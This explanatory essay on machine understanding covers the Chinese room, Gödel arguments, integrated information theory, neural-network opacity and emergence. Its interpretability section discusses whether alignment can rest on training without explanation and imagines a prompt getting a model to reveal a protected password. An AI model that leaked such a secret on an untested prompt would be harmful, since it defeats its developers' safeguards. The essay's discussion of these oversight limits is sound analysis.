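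If Searle's Chinese room argument is sound, it limits what a program can understand but not how it can behave, since it grants from the start that the program's answers are perfect. In 2010 Searle said the conclusion was also about consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the original argument doesn't directly support this change. Someone who separates understanding from consciousness could hold that a program understands Chinese without feeling anything, or that a robot has a dog's experiences but understands no language.

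Another way to judge whether a system understands is to ask how it arrives at its answers. The Chinese room argument applies equally to all programs, including one that only looks up stored replies, like a machine Block imagined. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that what researchers have found inside language models makes it increasingly hard to dismiss them as imitators of linguistic patterns. They say that the findings support this only in combination with a theory of what understanding is, and that the models differ from people in using many dissimilar mechanisms side by side. Searle would not be persuaded, because he considered any amount of internal organisation to be more syntax, but for those who think that understanding is a matter of organisation, these findings are the relevant evidence.

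### The argument from Gödel's theorem

A formal system consists of axioms and rules of proof so exact that a machine can check every step. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent formal system F that includes simple arithmetic, a sentence G that amounts to "F does not prove this sentence". If F proved G, it could also prove that this proof exists, which is the opposite of G, so F would be inconsistent. A consistent F therefore doesn't prove G. Since that is what G states, G is true.

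In *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), the philosopher J. R. Lucas used Gödel's theorem to argue that minds are not machines. A machine has a fixed number of starting assumptions and types of operation, so the statements it can produce as true correspond to the theorems of some formal system. If the machine is consistent, it can't produce that system's G, but a human mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true. Lucas concluded that no machine can do everything a human mind can do.

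Adding G to the machine's axioms doesn't help, because the enlarged machine has a new Gödel sentence. A built-in procedure that keeps adding such sentences forever doesn't help either, because the procedure is itself a definite rule, and a machine that follows it also has a Gödel sentence. Alan Turing had objected that a person can outdo only one machine at a time, while other machines could give the right answer. Lucas replied that one is enough, because anyone who claims that the mind is a machine must mean a particular machine, and that machine will have a Gödel sentence it cannot prove.

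The problem is the step where the mathematician sees that G is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox* points out that F can prove this conditional itself. To know something the machine can't prove, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. Gödel's second theorem shows that F can't prove this if it is consistent. Mathematicians have good reasons to believe that a short list of familiar axioms is consistent. But a formal system that matched everything a mathematician could ever prove might be too complicated for anyone to examine, and then nobody could see that its Gödel sentence was true.

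People might instead be inconsistent machines, as Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas, and Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to those. Lucas answered that an inconsistent formal system proves every statement, whereas people withdraw a claim when they notice a contradiction. He thought their inconsistencies were mistakes and that a mind may reasonably assert its own consistency. But he also mentioned naive set theory, which was deeply embedded in ordinary thinking until it turned out to be inconsistent. His argument requires a mind to know that it is consistent, and reasonable confidence isn't enough for that.

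In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose developed a version meant to avoid this objection. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, distinguishes it from Penrose's more familiar argument in the same book and considers it more interesting. Suppose a mathematician knows that her reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths, and assumes that she is the system F. Then F is sound, and so is the larger system that adds the axiom "she is F" to F. She can therefore see that the larger system's Gödel sentence is true. But the larger system should be able to prove everything she can conclude from the assumption, and it can't prove its own Gödel sentence, so she isn't F.

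Chalmers replies that the first assumption is at fault, and shows that a reasoner who claims to know that her own reasoning is sound runs into a contradiction whether or not she is a machine. Shapiro, in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, finds a related problem. Penrose's argument seems to need a notion of truth that applies to all sentences, even those about their own truth. Such a notion makes the premises inconsistent, in much the same way that "this sentence is false" leads to a contradiction.

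Gödel himself drew a more cautious conclusion, that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems that no human mind can ever solve. The philosopher Peter Koellner notes that Gödel called this a "mathematically established fact". The conclusion does not establish which of the two is true.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, if Lucas were right, nobody could build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as a human being. This is a claim about capability, so the proofs that machines have found are relevant to it, but they test it only indirectly. Anything Lean accepts, including OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture, is a theorem of a formal system, and Gödel's theorem never ruled out a machine finding such a proof. Lucas expected machines to outdo people in nearly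 every respect, and called the question they can't answer a rather trivial one. The new proofs don't contradict him, but they do refute the stronger idea that finding a hard and original proof takes an insight no computation can supply.

No single theorem could show that people can prove something no machine can, because a machine that tried every possible text in order of length would eventually reach any proof a person can write down. A difference could appear only between the complete set of truths people can reach and the complete set a given machine can reach. Gödel's reasoning doesn't require a human being either. In 1986, Natarajan Shankar used a computer to check a proof of the incompleteness theorem. A machine that outputs only what the proof checker Lean accepts can't output the Gödel sentence of Lean's logic, if that logic is consistent. A mathematician accepts the sentence because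 she trusts the logic to be consistent, and a language model without the Lean filter can write out the same argument from the same assumption.

Lucas allowed one exception to his argument. Turing had suggested that machines might change character above a critical level of complexity, as a nuclear pile does above a critical size. Lucas agreed that a complicated enough system of valves and relays might begin to have a mind of its own, but said it would then no longer count as a machine, because nobody could predict what it would do from the construction and initial state of its parts. Neural networks on chips don't fit this exception, because their weights, their input and any random numbers they use fix every output, even when the output surprises the people who trained them.

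### Integrated information theory

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced integrated information theory in 2004 as a theory of consciousness, and it has little to do with intelligence. It starts from the assumption that every experience has certain features, such as being unified, and derives what a physical system must be like to have them. Its central quantity, Φ (phi), measures how far the causal structure of a whole system exceeds that of its parts.

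A simplified version of the calculation uses two units that each store one bit. If each unit copies the other at every tick, you can work out the pair's previous state exactly from its present state, which gives two bits of information. One unit's present state tells you nothing about its own previous state, because it came from the other unit. The whole therefore has two bits more than the parts. If each unit copies itself instead, the pair still carries two bits, but each unit carries one of them, so the whole adds nothing. A network without loops, in which signals travel only from input to output, has a Φ of zero. The full theory uses more elaborate measures. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) notes that even inactive elements count in it, since a silent unit can still affect what happens next.

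The argument about computers is that consciousness depends on the integrated causal structure of a physical system, and that the hardware of an ordinary computer has very little of it, whatever program is running. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness: Here, There but Not Everywhere*, consider a computer that simulates a human brain down to its synapses. Each gate in the computer receives signals from only a few others and sends signals to only a few, so they suspect that the machine would break up into many tiny systems, each with a low Φ. They compare the case to a simulated giant star, which doesn't bend space-time around the computer. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) describes the position as a particularly strong form of anti-functionalism, because it implies that even human-level AI on a conventional computer would lack consciousness.

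This limit applies only to consciousness. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) separates "doing" from "being", and accepts that computers may soon replicate any human capacity without having experiences. It also says that an artificial brain made of silicon could be conscious if its physical causal structure were very similar to a natural brain's. Under the theory, then, the obstacle is how ordinary computers connect their gates, not the gates themselves.

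The star comparison doesn't settle much, because a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet but a simulated calculator gives real sums. Functionalists, who define mental states by the role they play in a system, think consciousness is like the sum, while Tononi and Koch think it is like the storm. Their claim about hardware is also an estimate, because an exact calculation has to compare the ways of dividing a system into parts. Even a system of 300 units can be divided into two groups in about 10⁹⁰ ways, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

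In 2014, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that the theory gives a very high Φ to simple arrangements of logic gates that do nothing anyone would call intelligent. Tononi accepted the result and went further, agreeing that even a plain square grid of XOR gates would be conscious if it were large enough. Aaronson took this as a refutation, while Tononi saw it as a surprising prediction of a theory that people should judge on other grounds.

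Experiments may be unable to decide between them. In 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues published the unfolding argument. A circuit with one XOR gate and a loop can track whether the number of 1s is odd by combining each new bit with its own last output. For three input bits, two XOR gates in a row give the same answer without a loop. In the same way, for any limited number of steps, a designer can replace a looping network with a larger one that has no loops and behaves identically. The theory may assign a high Φ to the looping network but must assign zero to its replacement. Yet researchers learn about experience from what their subjects say and do, which would be the same for both networks. Doerig and colleagues conclude that theories of this kind are either false or outside science. Defenders of integrated information theory answer that people know their own experience before they do any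 experiments, and that a theory of consciousness can start from that knowledge.

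## If every weight is known, what is still unknown?

People who inspect a neural network can end up in the position of the visitor to Leibniz's mill, even if they have no interest in consciousness and only want to know how the network gets its answers. The argument that access to all the parts doesn't explain a network has five premises:

1. Anyone who has a network's file knows its architecture and every weight.
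2. From these, they can compute its output for any input.
3. For most of what a large network does, nobody can say by what method it gets from the input to the output.
4. Nobody can say in much detail what it will do with new kinds of input without running it.
5. An explanation of the network's behaviour would describe its method, and would let people predict at least some of that behaviour without running the network.

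Complete knowledge of a network's parts is therefore not an explanation of its behaviour.

This conclusion is weaker than the claim that networks are inexplicable, because somebody might still find an explanation by studying the parts. The abstract of a philosophy talk, *Interpreting opacity*, calls it puzzling that leading designers describe these systems as opaque when people know everything that goes on inside them. Few people deny that the file contains all the weights, or that the weights determine the output. People disagree about whether a method is missing and whether an explanation has to include one.

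### What the weights provide on their own

In this argument, knowing every weight means being able to look up any of them, since nobody could hold 7 billion numbers in mind. Computing an output means running the network or doing the same arithmetic somewhere else. Most language models pick tokens partly at random, but anyone who records the random numbers can reproduce the text, apart from small differences in how chips round numbers.

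Simulation shows only what a network does with one input at a time. For example, a threshold unit with four inputs might have weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 and a threshold of 10. Those five numbers describe it completely. For the input 1011, the sum is 8 + 2 + 1 = 11, so the unit outputs 1. The unit can also be described in words as testing whether its inputs form a binary number with a value of at least 10. Anyone who knows this can see that no input beginning with 0 turns the unit on, because the other three bits add up to 7 at most.

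With four inputs, a person could also establish this by running the unit on all eight input patterns that begin with 0. But a similar unit might have 100 inputs, weights that double from 1 to 2⁹⁹, and a threshold of 10 × 2⁹⁶. About 6 × 10²⁹ of its input patterns begin with 0. Trying them all at a billion per second would take a computer about 20 trillion years, but the argument in words would stay the same length.

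Many questions about language models have this form. For example, a developer might want to know whether any possible prompt will get a model to reveal a password. Such questions are easy to answer for the single unit by reading its weights, but nobody has a general way to do that for a model with 7 billion weights.

### The dispute of 2026

Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) deny in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks* that a network's mechanism is a mystery. They argue that it is "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst" to apply mysterianism, the view that people can never understand the human mind, to machines that engineers built. People know a network's structure because they designed it. They also know what it is for and which mathematical function it is meant to approximate.

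Each unit in a neural network does much the same arithmetic as logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up weighted evidence and converts the total into a probability. Statisticians understand this method. As part of their case, Guest and colleagues ask what is different about hundreds or thousands of units if people understand one.

They also object to treating surprising behaviour as a sign of ignorance. Physicists know the equations for a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, but nobody can predict its motion for long. Databases surprise their users too. They think the part of a network people don't understand is the data it stores in compressed form, and that this is ignorance about the world more than about the machine. They add that "understanding" isn't a technical term in this debate, and that talk of mystery helps to sell AI.

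The pendulum shows that people can understand a mechanism without being able to predict what it does, so it is a good objection to any argument that rests on prediction alone. But it differs from a neural network in two ways. A pendulum is hard to predict because tiny errors in measuring its starting position grow quickly, whereas a network's file gives every number exactly. And a network that has learned chess may well be following a procedure nobody has identified, which physicists don't suspect of a pendulum once they have its equations.

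Alon Zakai, a software engineer at Google with a doctorate in neural computation, discusses the missing procedure in a reply titled *We Don't Understand Neural Networks at the Algorithmic Level* (2026). He agrees that people know the task and the arithmetic, but says they don't know the algorithm that connects them. A single unit can't even pick out the legal moves in a chess position, while large networks play at a level comparable to top human players. Networks of units can in principle carry out any algorithm, so knowing how one unit works isn't enough to identify the algorithm a particular network uses.

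Guest and colleagues could answer that the algorithm is of little interest, because they also hold that networks are "turbo-charged statistical models" that can provide only correlations. That claim is hard to maintain for all trained networks, because the tiny transformers that evaluate nested logical expressions learned an exact procedure. But a language model may be less orderly, and Zakai himself says it's an open question whether training searches the whole space of algorithms or only a small part of it.

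He similarly says that the same games can produce different chess networks, because there are many ways to compress data and each is an algorithm. In 2023, the writer Ted Chiang gave the example of a file containing a million worked sums. The best way to shrink the file would probably be to work out the rules of arithmetic and write a calculator program, which could then do sums that weren't in the file. A table of the million answers would match the calculator on every stored sum but couldn't answer any others. So knowing that a network stores its data doesn't tell us how it will handle new inputs.

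Zakai also tested a language model by giving it a scene from a fantasy novel, in which a soldier shouts at a man called Crevyzik to run, and asking for a one-sentence description. The model described the scene correctly, although the name surely appears nowhere in its training text. It may handle names the way algebra handles variables, so that any name would work, or it may use a cruder method that happens to work here. Both methods would give the same answer for this scene but could give different answers for a harder one.

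Zakai's argument is stronger here, since two networks can have the same purpose and the same kind of units and still work by different methods. But it may be too simple to say that a network has one algorithm. *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition* (Angelou, 2025) calls Marr's levels a "leaky abstraction" when applied to language models, because we have to choose where one level ends and the next begins, and justify that choice. Even the three-unit XOR network has two equally accurate descriptions, and knowing its nine numbers doesn't help us choose between them. We can say that it checks that at least one input is on and that not both are, or that it adds the inputs and checks that the sum is neither below 1 nor above 1.

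### The recipe and the trained network

People design some parts of a neural network but not others. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. They understand this code, teach it to students and can change it for new problems. After training, the network has millions of weights. They can inspect every weight and every step of the calculation, but say that neither they nor anyone they know feels able to explain how the network tells a cat from a dog.

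In *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, Gyges also argues that people understand the training recipe because somebody had to write it down, but nobody wrote down what gradient descent then put into the weights. People usually reverse-engineer a product because its maker won't tell them how it works, but here the makers have to do it themselves.

A network's architecture and training rule don't determine whether it only memorises its training examples or also learns something that works on new ones. In a 2017 experiment, Zhang and colleagues took standard collections of labelled pictures, shuffled the labels at random and trained networks on the result. The networks learned the shuffled labels of the training pictures, which they could do only by memorising them. When trained with the correct labels, networks of the same kind do well on pictures they have never seen, so they must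 be doing more than memorising. The researchers found that existing mathematical theories of learning couldn't account for the difference, and four years later they still considered a full account a challenge.

Lillicrap and Kording suggest that a useful description of a trained network would let a programmer write an equally good one directly, without training. We would then understand the network as well as the code that trains it. Tic-tac-toe is easy to describe this way. It has 255,168 possible games, but a player needs only three rules to never lose. People have long tried to distil Go into instruction books, with little success, and however many rules a player learns, the ones left out still matter. Computer scientists have had difficulty compressing networks that recognise everyday photographs to fewer than about 100,000 numbers, and nobody can read the compressed versions.

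Lillicrap and Kording think the reason is that the world is full of facts that no general principle implies, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them. A network that recognises things as well as people do has to contain a great many of these facts. The two also doubt that networks will turn out to be like gases, which physicists can describe by temperature and pressure without following each atom. That works because the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past. Lillicrap and Kording point out that neither is true of brain cells. Zakai uses a similar comparison, with billiard balls, to show that there can be more to understand about a collection than about one member. He may be right even if networks have no equivalent of temperature.

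But a network that holds many facts may still use a method that can be described briefly. The entries in a telephone directory follow no rule, but a sentence can explain how to look one up. Writing the network by hand requires both the facts and the method, so a network could fail that test and still have a method that people can describe. Lillicrap and Kording leave several outcomes open, including a proof that such networks are impossible to understand, or a future AI that could understand them when people can't.

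Another view is that people are looking for the wrong thing. In a 2023 column for CACM, a magazine for computer scientists, Robin Hill discusses a network that recognises dogs. People expect to find units in it for a wet nose, ears and fur, and are puzzled when they don't. Hill sees no reason to expect a machine to use the features that people name. People may not use those features either, and may recognise a dog by its gait or the tilt of its head without realising it. Hill concludes that a network is a white box, and that it seems mysterious only when people try to force its results into familiar concepts.

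A network could have a definite method that no human language has words for. Research has yet to establish how often that happens. Chess networks are an encouraging case. Zakai notes that what they compute after training often corresponds to human players' ideas, such as the value of the pieces or whether the queen is in danger.

### Do the weights count as an explanation?

Some philosophers would deny that an explanation has to describe a method. *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* (Buijsman and Durán, 2024) quotes Gualtiero Piccinini's proposal that a set of weights can itself explain an ability, because the system has the ability as a result of operating according to those weights. If he is right, anyone who has the weights already has an explanation.

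Whether "because of its weights" is a satisfactory answer depends on the question. It explains why a network can read handwritten digits when an otherwise identical one with random weights can't, since the weights are the only difference between them. It doesn't explain why the network read a particular digit as a 7 and not as a 1, because it would be equally true if the network had said 1. Explaining that requires identifying what in the image, and in how the network processes it, made the difference.

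"Epistemic opacity", the standard philosophical term for the problem, is ambiguous in much the same way as "black box". According to the philosopher Paul Humphreys, whose definition Buijsman and Durán quote, a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person doesn't know all the "epistemically relevant elements" of the process. Opacity can therefore disappear as people learn more. Whether a neural network is opaque to someone who knows every weight depends on whether the relevant elements are only the weights and the operations or also include the method. Humphreys's definition states the problem precisely, but it can't settle whether Guest and her colleagues or Zakai is right.

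Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that scientists often don't need to understand a network to learn from it. One of her examples is a climate simulation that has to compute factorials, such as 4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24. The program can keep a running product (4, 12, 24), or it can first break the problem into smaller factorials and multiply everything at the end. Both methods give the same answer, so a climate scientist can ignore the difference. It matters only to someone who asks about the program itself, for instance because they need to track its state halfway through.

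Her other main example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which two kinds of coin sit on a board. A coin moves to the nearest free space if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind, and the process ends when no coin has to move. The board ends up segregated, even though the rule lets a coin stay where it is in a minority. Researchers don't have to follow each coin to learn from the model that mild preferences could produce segregation. To learn whether such preferences do so in real cities, they need evidence about how people choose where to live. Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty", and argues that it limits what scientists can learn from a neural network far more than the network's opacity does.

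Sullivan applies this to Deep Patient, a network that learned from the medical records of about 700,000 people and predicts diseases as varied as diabetes and schizophrenia. One of its makers said that "we can build these models, but we don't know how they work". Sullivan replies that the makers know enough to see that past records contain the information needed to predict schizophrenia, and that medical researchers should find out why the records contain it.

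Her critics doubt that a network is much like a factorial, which has a short definition that covers every number. No such definition exists for "is a picture of a 7", and a standard collection of handwritten digits gives the right answer for only 70,000 of the roughly 10²³⁶ possible black-and-white images of that size. People can therefore know which function a network is supposed to compute without knowing which one it does compute, and the difference can be dangerous. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues described a project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. A model made of readable rules had learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. Those patients had died less often in the records because hospitals had given them intensive care. A neural network made more accurate predictions, but the researchers didn't dare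 use it because they couldn't tell what other patterns like this it had learned.

The objection doesn't show that opacity always matters, and Sullivan could describe the pneumonia case as a failure to check the link between the model and the world. But to check that link, the researchers had to know what the model relied on. Sullivan also grants that black boxes can hinder our understanding of how a model works, and the argument about weights and methods requires only that.

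### Simulation, prediction, explanation and control

People who say they understand a machine may mean that they can reproduce what it does, predict what it will do, explain why it does it, or change it. Full access to a neural network helps much more with some of these than with others.

| Ability | Typical question | What full access provides |
|---|---|---|
| Simulate | What does the network output for this input? | The exact answer, at the cost of running it |
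| Predict without running | How will it treat a kind of input that nobody has tried? | Some general expectations, few details |
| Explain | By what method did it get this output and not another? | The raw material, but no method for reading it |
| Control | How can people make it behave differently? | A powerful method for changing it, with no guarantee for untested inputs |

We can predict some of what a network will do. A language model will almost certainly answer an English question in English, and McCoy and colleagues correctly predicted from the training task alone that GPT-4 would count better when the answer was a common number. Such predictions come from knowing the task and the data, so they don't require the weights. They are least reliable for unfamiliar inputs. Buijsman and Durán describe a network that replaced part of a climate model. It was highly accurate on conditions like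 those in its training data, but it failed when the sea surface was more than 4 °C warmer. Its developers had every weight, but they discovered this limit by testing.

Full access helps most with control, which was the subject of an exchange in 2023. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Nora Belrose, who led interpretability research at EleutherAI, offered a "white box argument" for optimism about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend (Belrose, 2023). She argued that networks are white boxes because people can read and change anything inside them. She said they are a kind of computer program, which people can analyse and manipulate at essentially no cost.

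A critic replied that a trained model is like a program with a billion unlabelled parameters and no documentation. Reading the parameters is easy, but finding out what they do takes researchers weeks or months, even for tiny parts of models that are already out of date. The critic compared this to walking past a suitcase full of money in a rubbish container, which anyone could take but nobody does because nobody knows it's there.

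Belrose answered that gradient descent makes networks different from other large programs. A person who wanted to change how a terabyte of compiled code behaves would first have to take the program apart. Gradient descent can change a network's behaviour even if nobody knows what any weight is for. She thought this was enough for adequate alignment and doubted that tracing a network's circuits would be very useful.

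She was right that people can change a network without understanding it, since that is how training works. But as the critic pointed out, being easy to change doesn't make something a white box. A sealed box could have dozens of knobs on the outside. An old thermostat with a broken dial can't be adjusted, but a 30-second explanation is enough for anyone to understand how its strip of two metals bends as it warms up and flips a switch.

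The password example also illustrates a limit of control without explanation. Suppose the developer trains the model to keep the password secret, and it then refuses every request she tries. The model may have learned to withhold the password always, or only when a request resembles those in training. Her tests are consistent with both possibilities. More testing can narrow down the options, and for many purposes that is good enough. People rely on medicines whose action nobody fully understands, and Buijsman and Durán discuss the view that a good record of tests and successful use can justify trust in an opaque model. That record is weakest for rare situations and those nobody thought to test.

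### How much of the dispute is about words?

Much is still unknown. In *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes (2023) responds to a later essay in which Belrose and Quintin Pope repeated the white-box claim. He was tired of arguing over "black box" and "white box", which different fields use differently, and suggested that everyone stop using both terms. He offered two statements to replace them, which he hoped both sides could accept.

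People can view every weight and every intermediate value in a language model, and can apply gradient descent to it, whereas nobody can do that even with the brain of a mouse. Yet if a model reliably writes "apple" after a certain prompt, it might take decades of work to explain satisfactorily why it didn't write "banana". By contrast, if an aeroplane tends to tip to the left in thin air, its designers can probably find out why fairly quickly. Having full access to a model is compatible with being unable to explain its output, and Byrnes thought that neither fact was enough by itself to make anyone an optimist or a pessimist about AI.

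The same treatment works for much of the 2026 dispute. Guest and colleagues and Zakai agree about the structure of networks, the arithmetic of a unit and the purpose of training. Guest and her colleagues use "mechanism" to mean this structure, while interpretability researchers use it to mean the algorithm that the structure carries out. Zakai says that scientists also use "understanding" in ways that differ from Guest and her colleagues' definition, and that understanding comes in degrees, but he doesn't call their definition wrong. He also shares their impatience with people who argue that networks might be conscious because nobody knows how they work. That conclusion doesn't follow from a gap in what people know about an algorithm.

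Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on what the words mean. Belrose and her critics expected different things from control without explanation, and who was right depends on how trained models behave in untested situations. Guest and her colleagues' claim that networks can provide only correlations is about what happens inside networks, so researchers can check it case by case. Byrnes's "decades" was a guess about how hard a research problem is, and better tools could prove it wrong.

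A satisfying answer may not always exist. Gyges suspects that as systems become more efficient, the only correct explanation of what they do may be the entire system. If a full account of why a model wrote "apple" had to be as long as the calculation that produced the word, further research couldn't shorten it.

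## Why does a large network do things its parts do not reveal?

A pocket calculator can add two long numbers, though none of its logic gates can do so alone. This isn't puzzling, because an engineer can explain how the gates work together. Almost every machine shows "emergence" in this loose sense, but the word usually means that even people who know the parts well can't predict what the whole will do. Physicists, philosophers and AI researchers define emergence in different ways, and a machine made of logic gates can satisfy only some of their definitions.

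### More is different

The best-known statement of the idea in physics is Anderson's *More Is Different* (1972). He accepted that the same basic laws govern all ordinary matter, including brains, but denied that people could therefore work out everything else from those laws.

One of his examples is ammonia. Its molecule is a small pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The laws of quantum mechanics don't favour either side of the base, and the nitrogen atom slips through it about 30 billion times a second, turning the pyramid inside out each time. Hydrogen phosphide has the same shape but weighs twice as much, and turns inside out a tenth as often. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, never does. All the sugar molecules that living things make spiral the same way, although the laws would allow the mirror image equally well. The same laws apply to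 ammonia and sugar, but the larger molecule has a lasting direction that nobody would guess from the laws alone. Physicists call this broken symmetry.

Another example is superconductivity, in which some cold materials carry electric current without resistance. Physicists had every law they needed to explain it 30 years before anyone did. They lacked an idea of how the electrons act together, and measuring single electrons more precisely wouldn't have supplied it. Someone who has a network's file is in much the same position. Physicists did eventually find the explanation, which is encouraging for people who study networks, though networks may be harder to explain because their weights, unlike electrons, aren't all alike.

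### Weak and strong emergence

Anderson thought that large systems obey the same laws as their parts. Some philosophers have defended a more radical idea, which Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, calls strong emergence. A strongly emergent property belongs to a whole but to none of its parts, and its direct influence on the parts doesn't come from the parts' own properties. Bedau considers this logically possible but "uncomfortably like magic", and finds little sign that science needs it.

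By his own, more modest definition, a large-scale state of a system is weakly emergent if we can derive it from the rules for the parts and the system's external conditions, but only by simulation, which means applying the rules step by step.

Bedau illustrates this with John Conway's Game of Life, which is played on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. Each cell has eight neighbours. At every step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive, and a live cell dies unless two or three of its neighbours are alive. Three live cells in a row will switch between a horizontal and a vertical line forever, which is easy to work out by hand. A five-cell pattern called the R pentomino is much harder to predict. It grows irregularly and throws off gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid. People had to run it to find out whether it would grow forever, and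 it settled down after 1,103 steps.

According to Bedau, even a being with perfect knowledge and enormous speed would have to run such a pattern, so weak emergence isn't a matter of human ignorance. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports an objection by the philosopher Jessica Wilson, who thinks a definition based on what can be derived describes only what somebody knows. Both sides agree that the parts fix the outcome.

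The parts of a neural network on a chip also determine what it does. Each gate's output follows from its inputs and its truth table, so anyone can derive what the network writes by working through the gates in order. For the network's behaviour to be strongly emergent, at least one gate would have to produce an output that differs from its truth table. Chips occasionally make such errors, but these have ordinary physical causes, and running the same file on a second chip would reveal them. A network's behaviour can therefore be at most weakly emergent.

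This argument covers only behaviour. Someone could still believe that a network has experiences beyond the activity of its gates, but those experiences couldn't change its output unless some gate violated its truth table.

Some of what networks do isn't even weakly emergent, because there is a shortcut to predicting it. For example, a one-line argument shows that the threshold unit with 100 inputs never turns on when its first input is 0. To show that a behaviour is weakly emergent, someone would have to prove that no such shortcut exists, which is much harder than looking for one and not finding it.

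### Computational irreducibility

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and the founder of a software company, calls a process computationally irreducible if there is no way to find its outcome with much less work than running it. Two tiny cellular automata show the difference between having a shortcut and apparently not having one. Each is a row of cells that are 0 or 1, and a new row replaces the old one at every step. In Rule 90, a cell's new value is the XOR of its two neighbours. In Rule 30, it is the left neighbour XOR (the cell itself OR the right neighbour). Starting from a single 1, they produce these rows:

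| Step | Rule 90 | Rule 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000010000 | 000010000 |
| 1 | 000101000 | 000111000 |
| 2 | 001000100 | 001100100 |
| 3 | 010101010 | 011011110 |
| 4 | 100000001 | 110010001 |

Rule 90 has a shortcut. When the number of steps is a power of two, exactly two cells are 1, one on each side of the starting cell and that many places away from it. Anyone can therefore describe row 1,048,576 without calculating the earlier rows, and a related formula covers the other rows. The middle column of Rule 30 begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and continues without an obvious pattern. Computing row 1,000 step by step takes about a million cell updates, and Wolfram has long conjectured that no method does much better.

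A proof of irreducibility would have to rule out every possible shortcut, including those nobody has thought of. Mathematicians have proved a related result for the Game of Life, that no method can tell, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever settle down. This follows because streams of gliders can act as signals and combine in AND, OR and NOT gates, which Conway showed can form a universal Turing machine. The result still allows shortcuts for individual patterns, such as the row of three cells.

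### Does training pick up whatever happens to work?

In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), Wolfram applied this idea to trained networks. He replaced the network with a grid in which every position applies one of two simple rules, such as AND or XOR, to values from the row before. To train it, he changed the rule at one random position and kept the change unless it made the result worse.

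In one experiment, the goal was a pattern that starts from a single cell and dies out after exactly 50 steps. The random search found many solutions, most of them tangled and with no recognisable plan. It usually missed a simple solution that uses the second rule in just one well-chosen place. Other grids were trained to compute a numerical function through 50,000 attempted changes, and Wolfram could describe how they did it only step by step.

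Wolfram concludes that training picks out, from an endless supply of complicated computations, ones that happen to give the right results, rather than building mechanisms. He compares a trained network to a wall made of whatever stones were lying around. The only explanation for the wall's particular pattern is which stones were there. If large networks are like this, Gyges is right to suspect that the only correct explanation of them may be the entire system.

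The experiments show that a search can end in a complicated solution even when a simple one exists. The claim that these complicated solutions are irreducible is a conjecture. Looking complicated to a person doesn't prove it, and Wolfram writes only that we can expect them to be irreducible. The experiments also don't test whether the claim extends to networks with billions of weights.

One of his own results also points the other way. When he started from a uniform grid and made the best available change at each step instead of a random one, the search found a slow but "mechanical" solution to a lifetime problem. That method is closer to gradient descent, though it got stuck on the numerical function. The task probably matters too. If the only goal is to last 50 steps, a tangled design that does so is as good as an orderly one. But a network that has to evaluate logical expressions longer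 than any in its training data gains a lot from a general procedure, and the tiny transformers that learned to do this found one.

Wolfram also allows for "pockets of computational reducibility", regularities that people can state briefly even though the details beneath them are irreducible. The gas laws are a familiar example. Bedau gives a smaller one from the Game of Life. People can run the game from many random starting grids, measure how often a glider soon appears, and state the result as a law of probability, even if they can't predict what any particular grid will do.

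### Emergent abilities of language models

Language models have a regularity of this kind. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) pointed out that the models' average error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers use more computation for training, over a range of more than seven orders of magnitude. But they argued that the models' abilities don't improve this smoothly. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extending the trend from small models. They took the general idea of emergence from Anderson.

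One of their examples was adding three-digit numbers. Versions of GPT-3, a model from 2020, scored close to zero when trained with fewer than about 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations, and scores rose sharply above that level. Another test was to judge whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the architecture might be at fault. A later model with a similar architecture did better than chance after about five times as much training computation as the largest models that had failed.

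Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p²⁰.

| Accuracy per token | Tokens right on average, out of 20 | Chance that all 20 are right |
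|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 14 | 0.08% |
| 0.80 | 16 | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 18 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 19.8 | 82% |

The middle column rises steadily, while the last one stays near zero and then rises sharply. When per-token accuracy goes from 0.90 to 0.99, the model gets fewer than two more tokens right on average, but its chance of a perfect answer goes from about 12% to 82%. Quanta Magazine reported that when Schaeffer and colleagues gave credit for each correct digit in a sum, the improvement was gradual.

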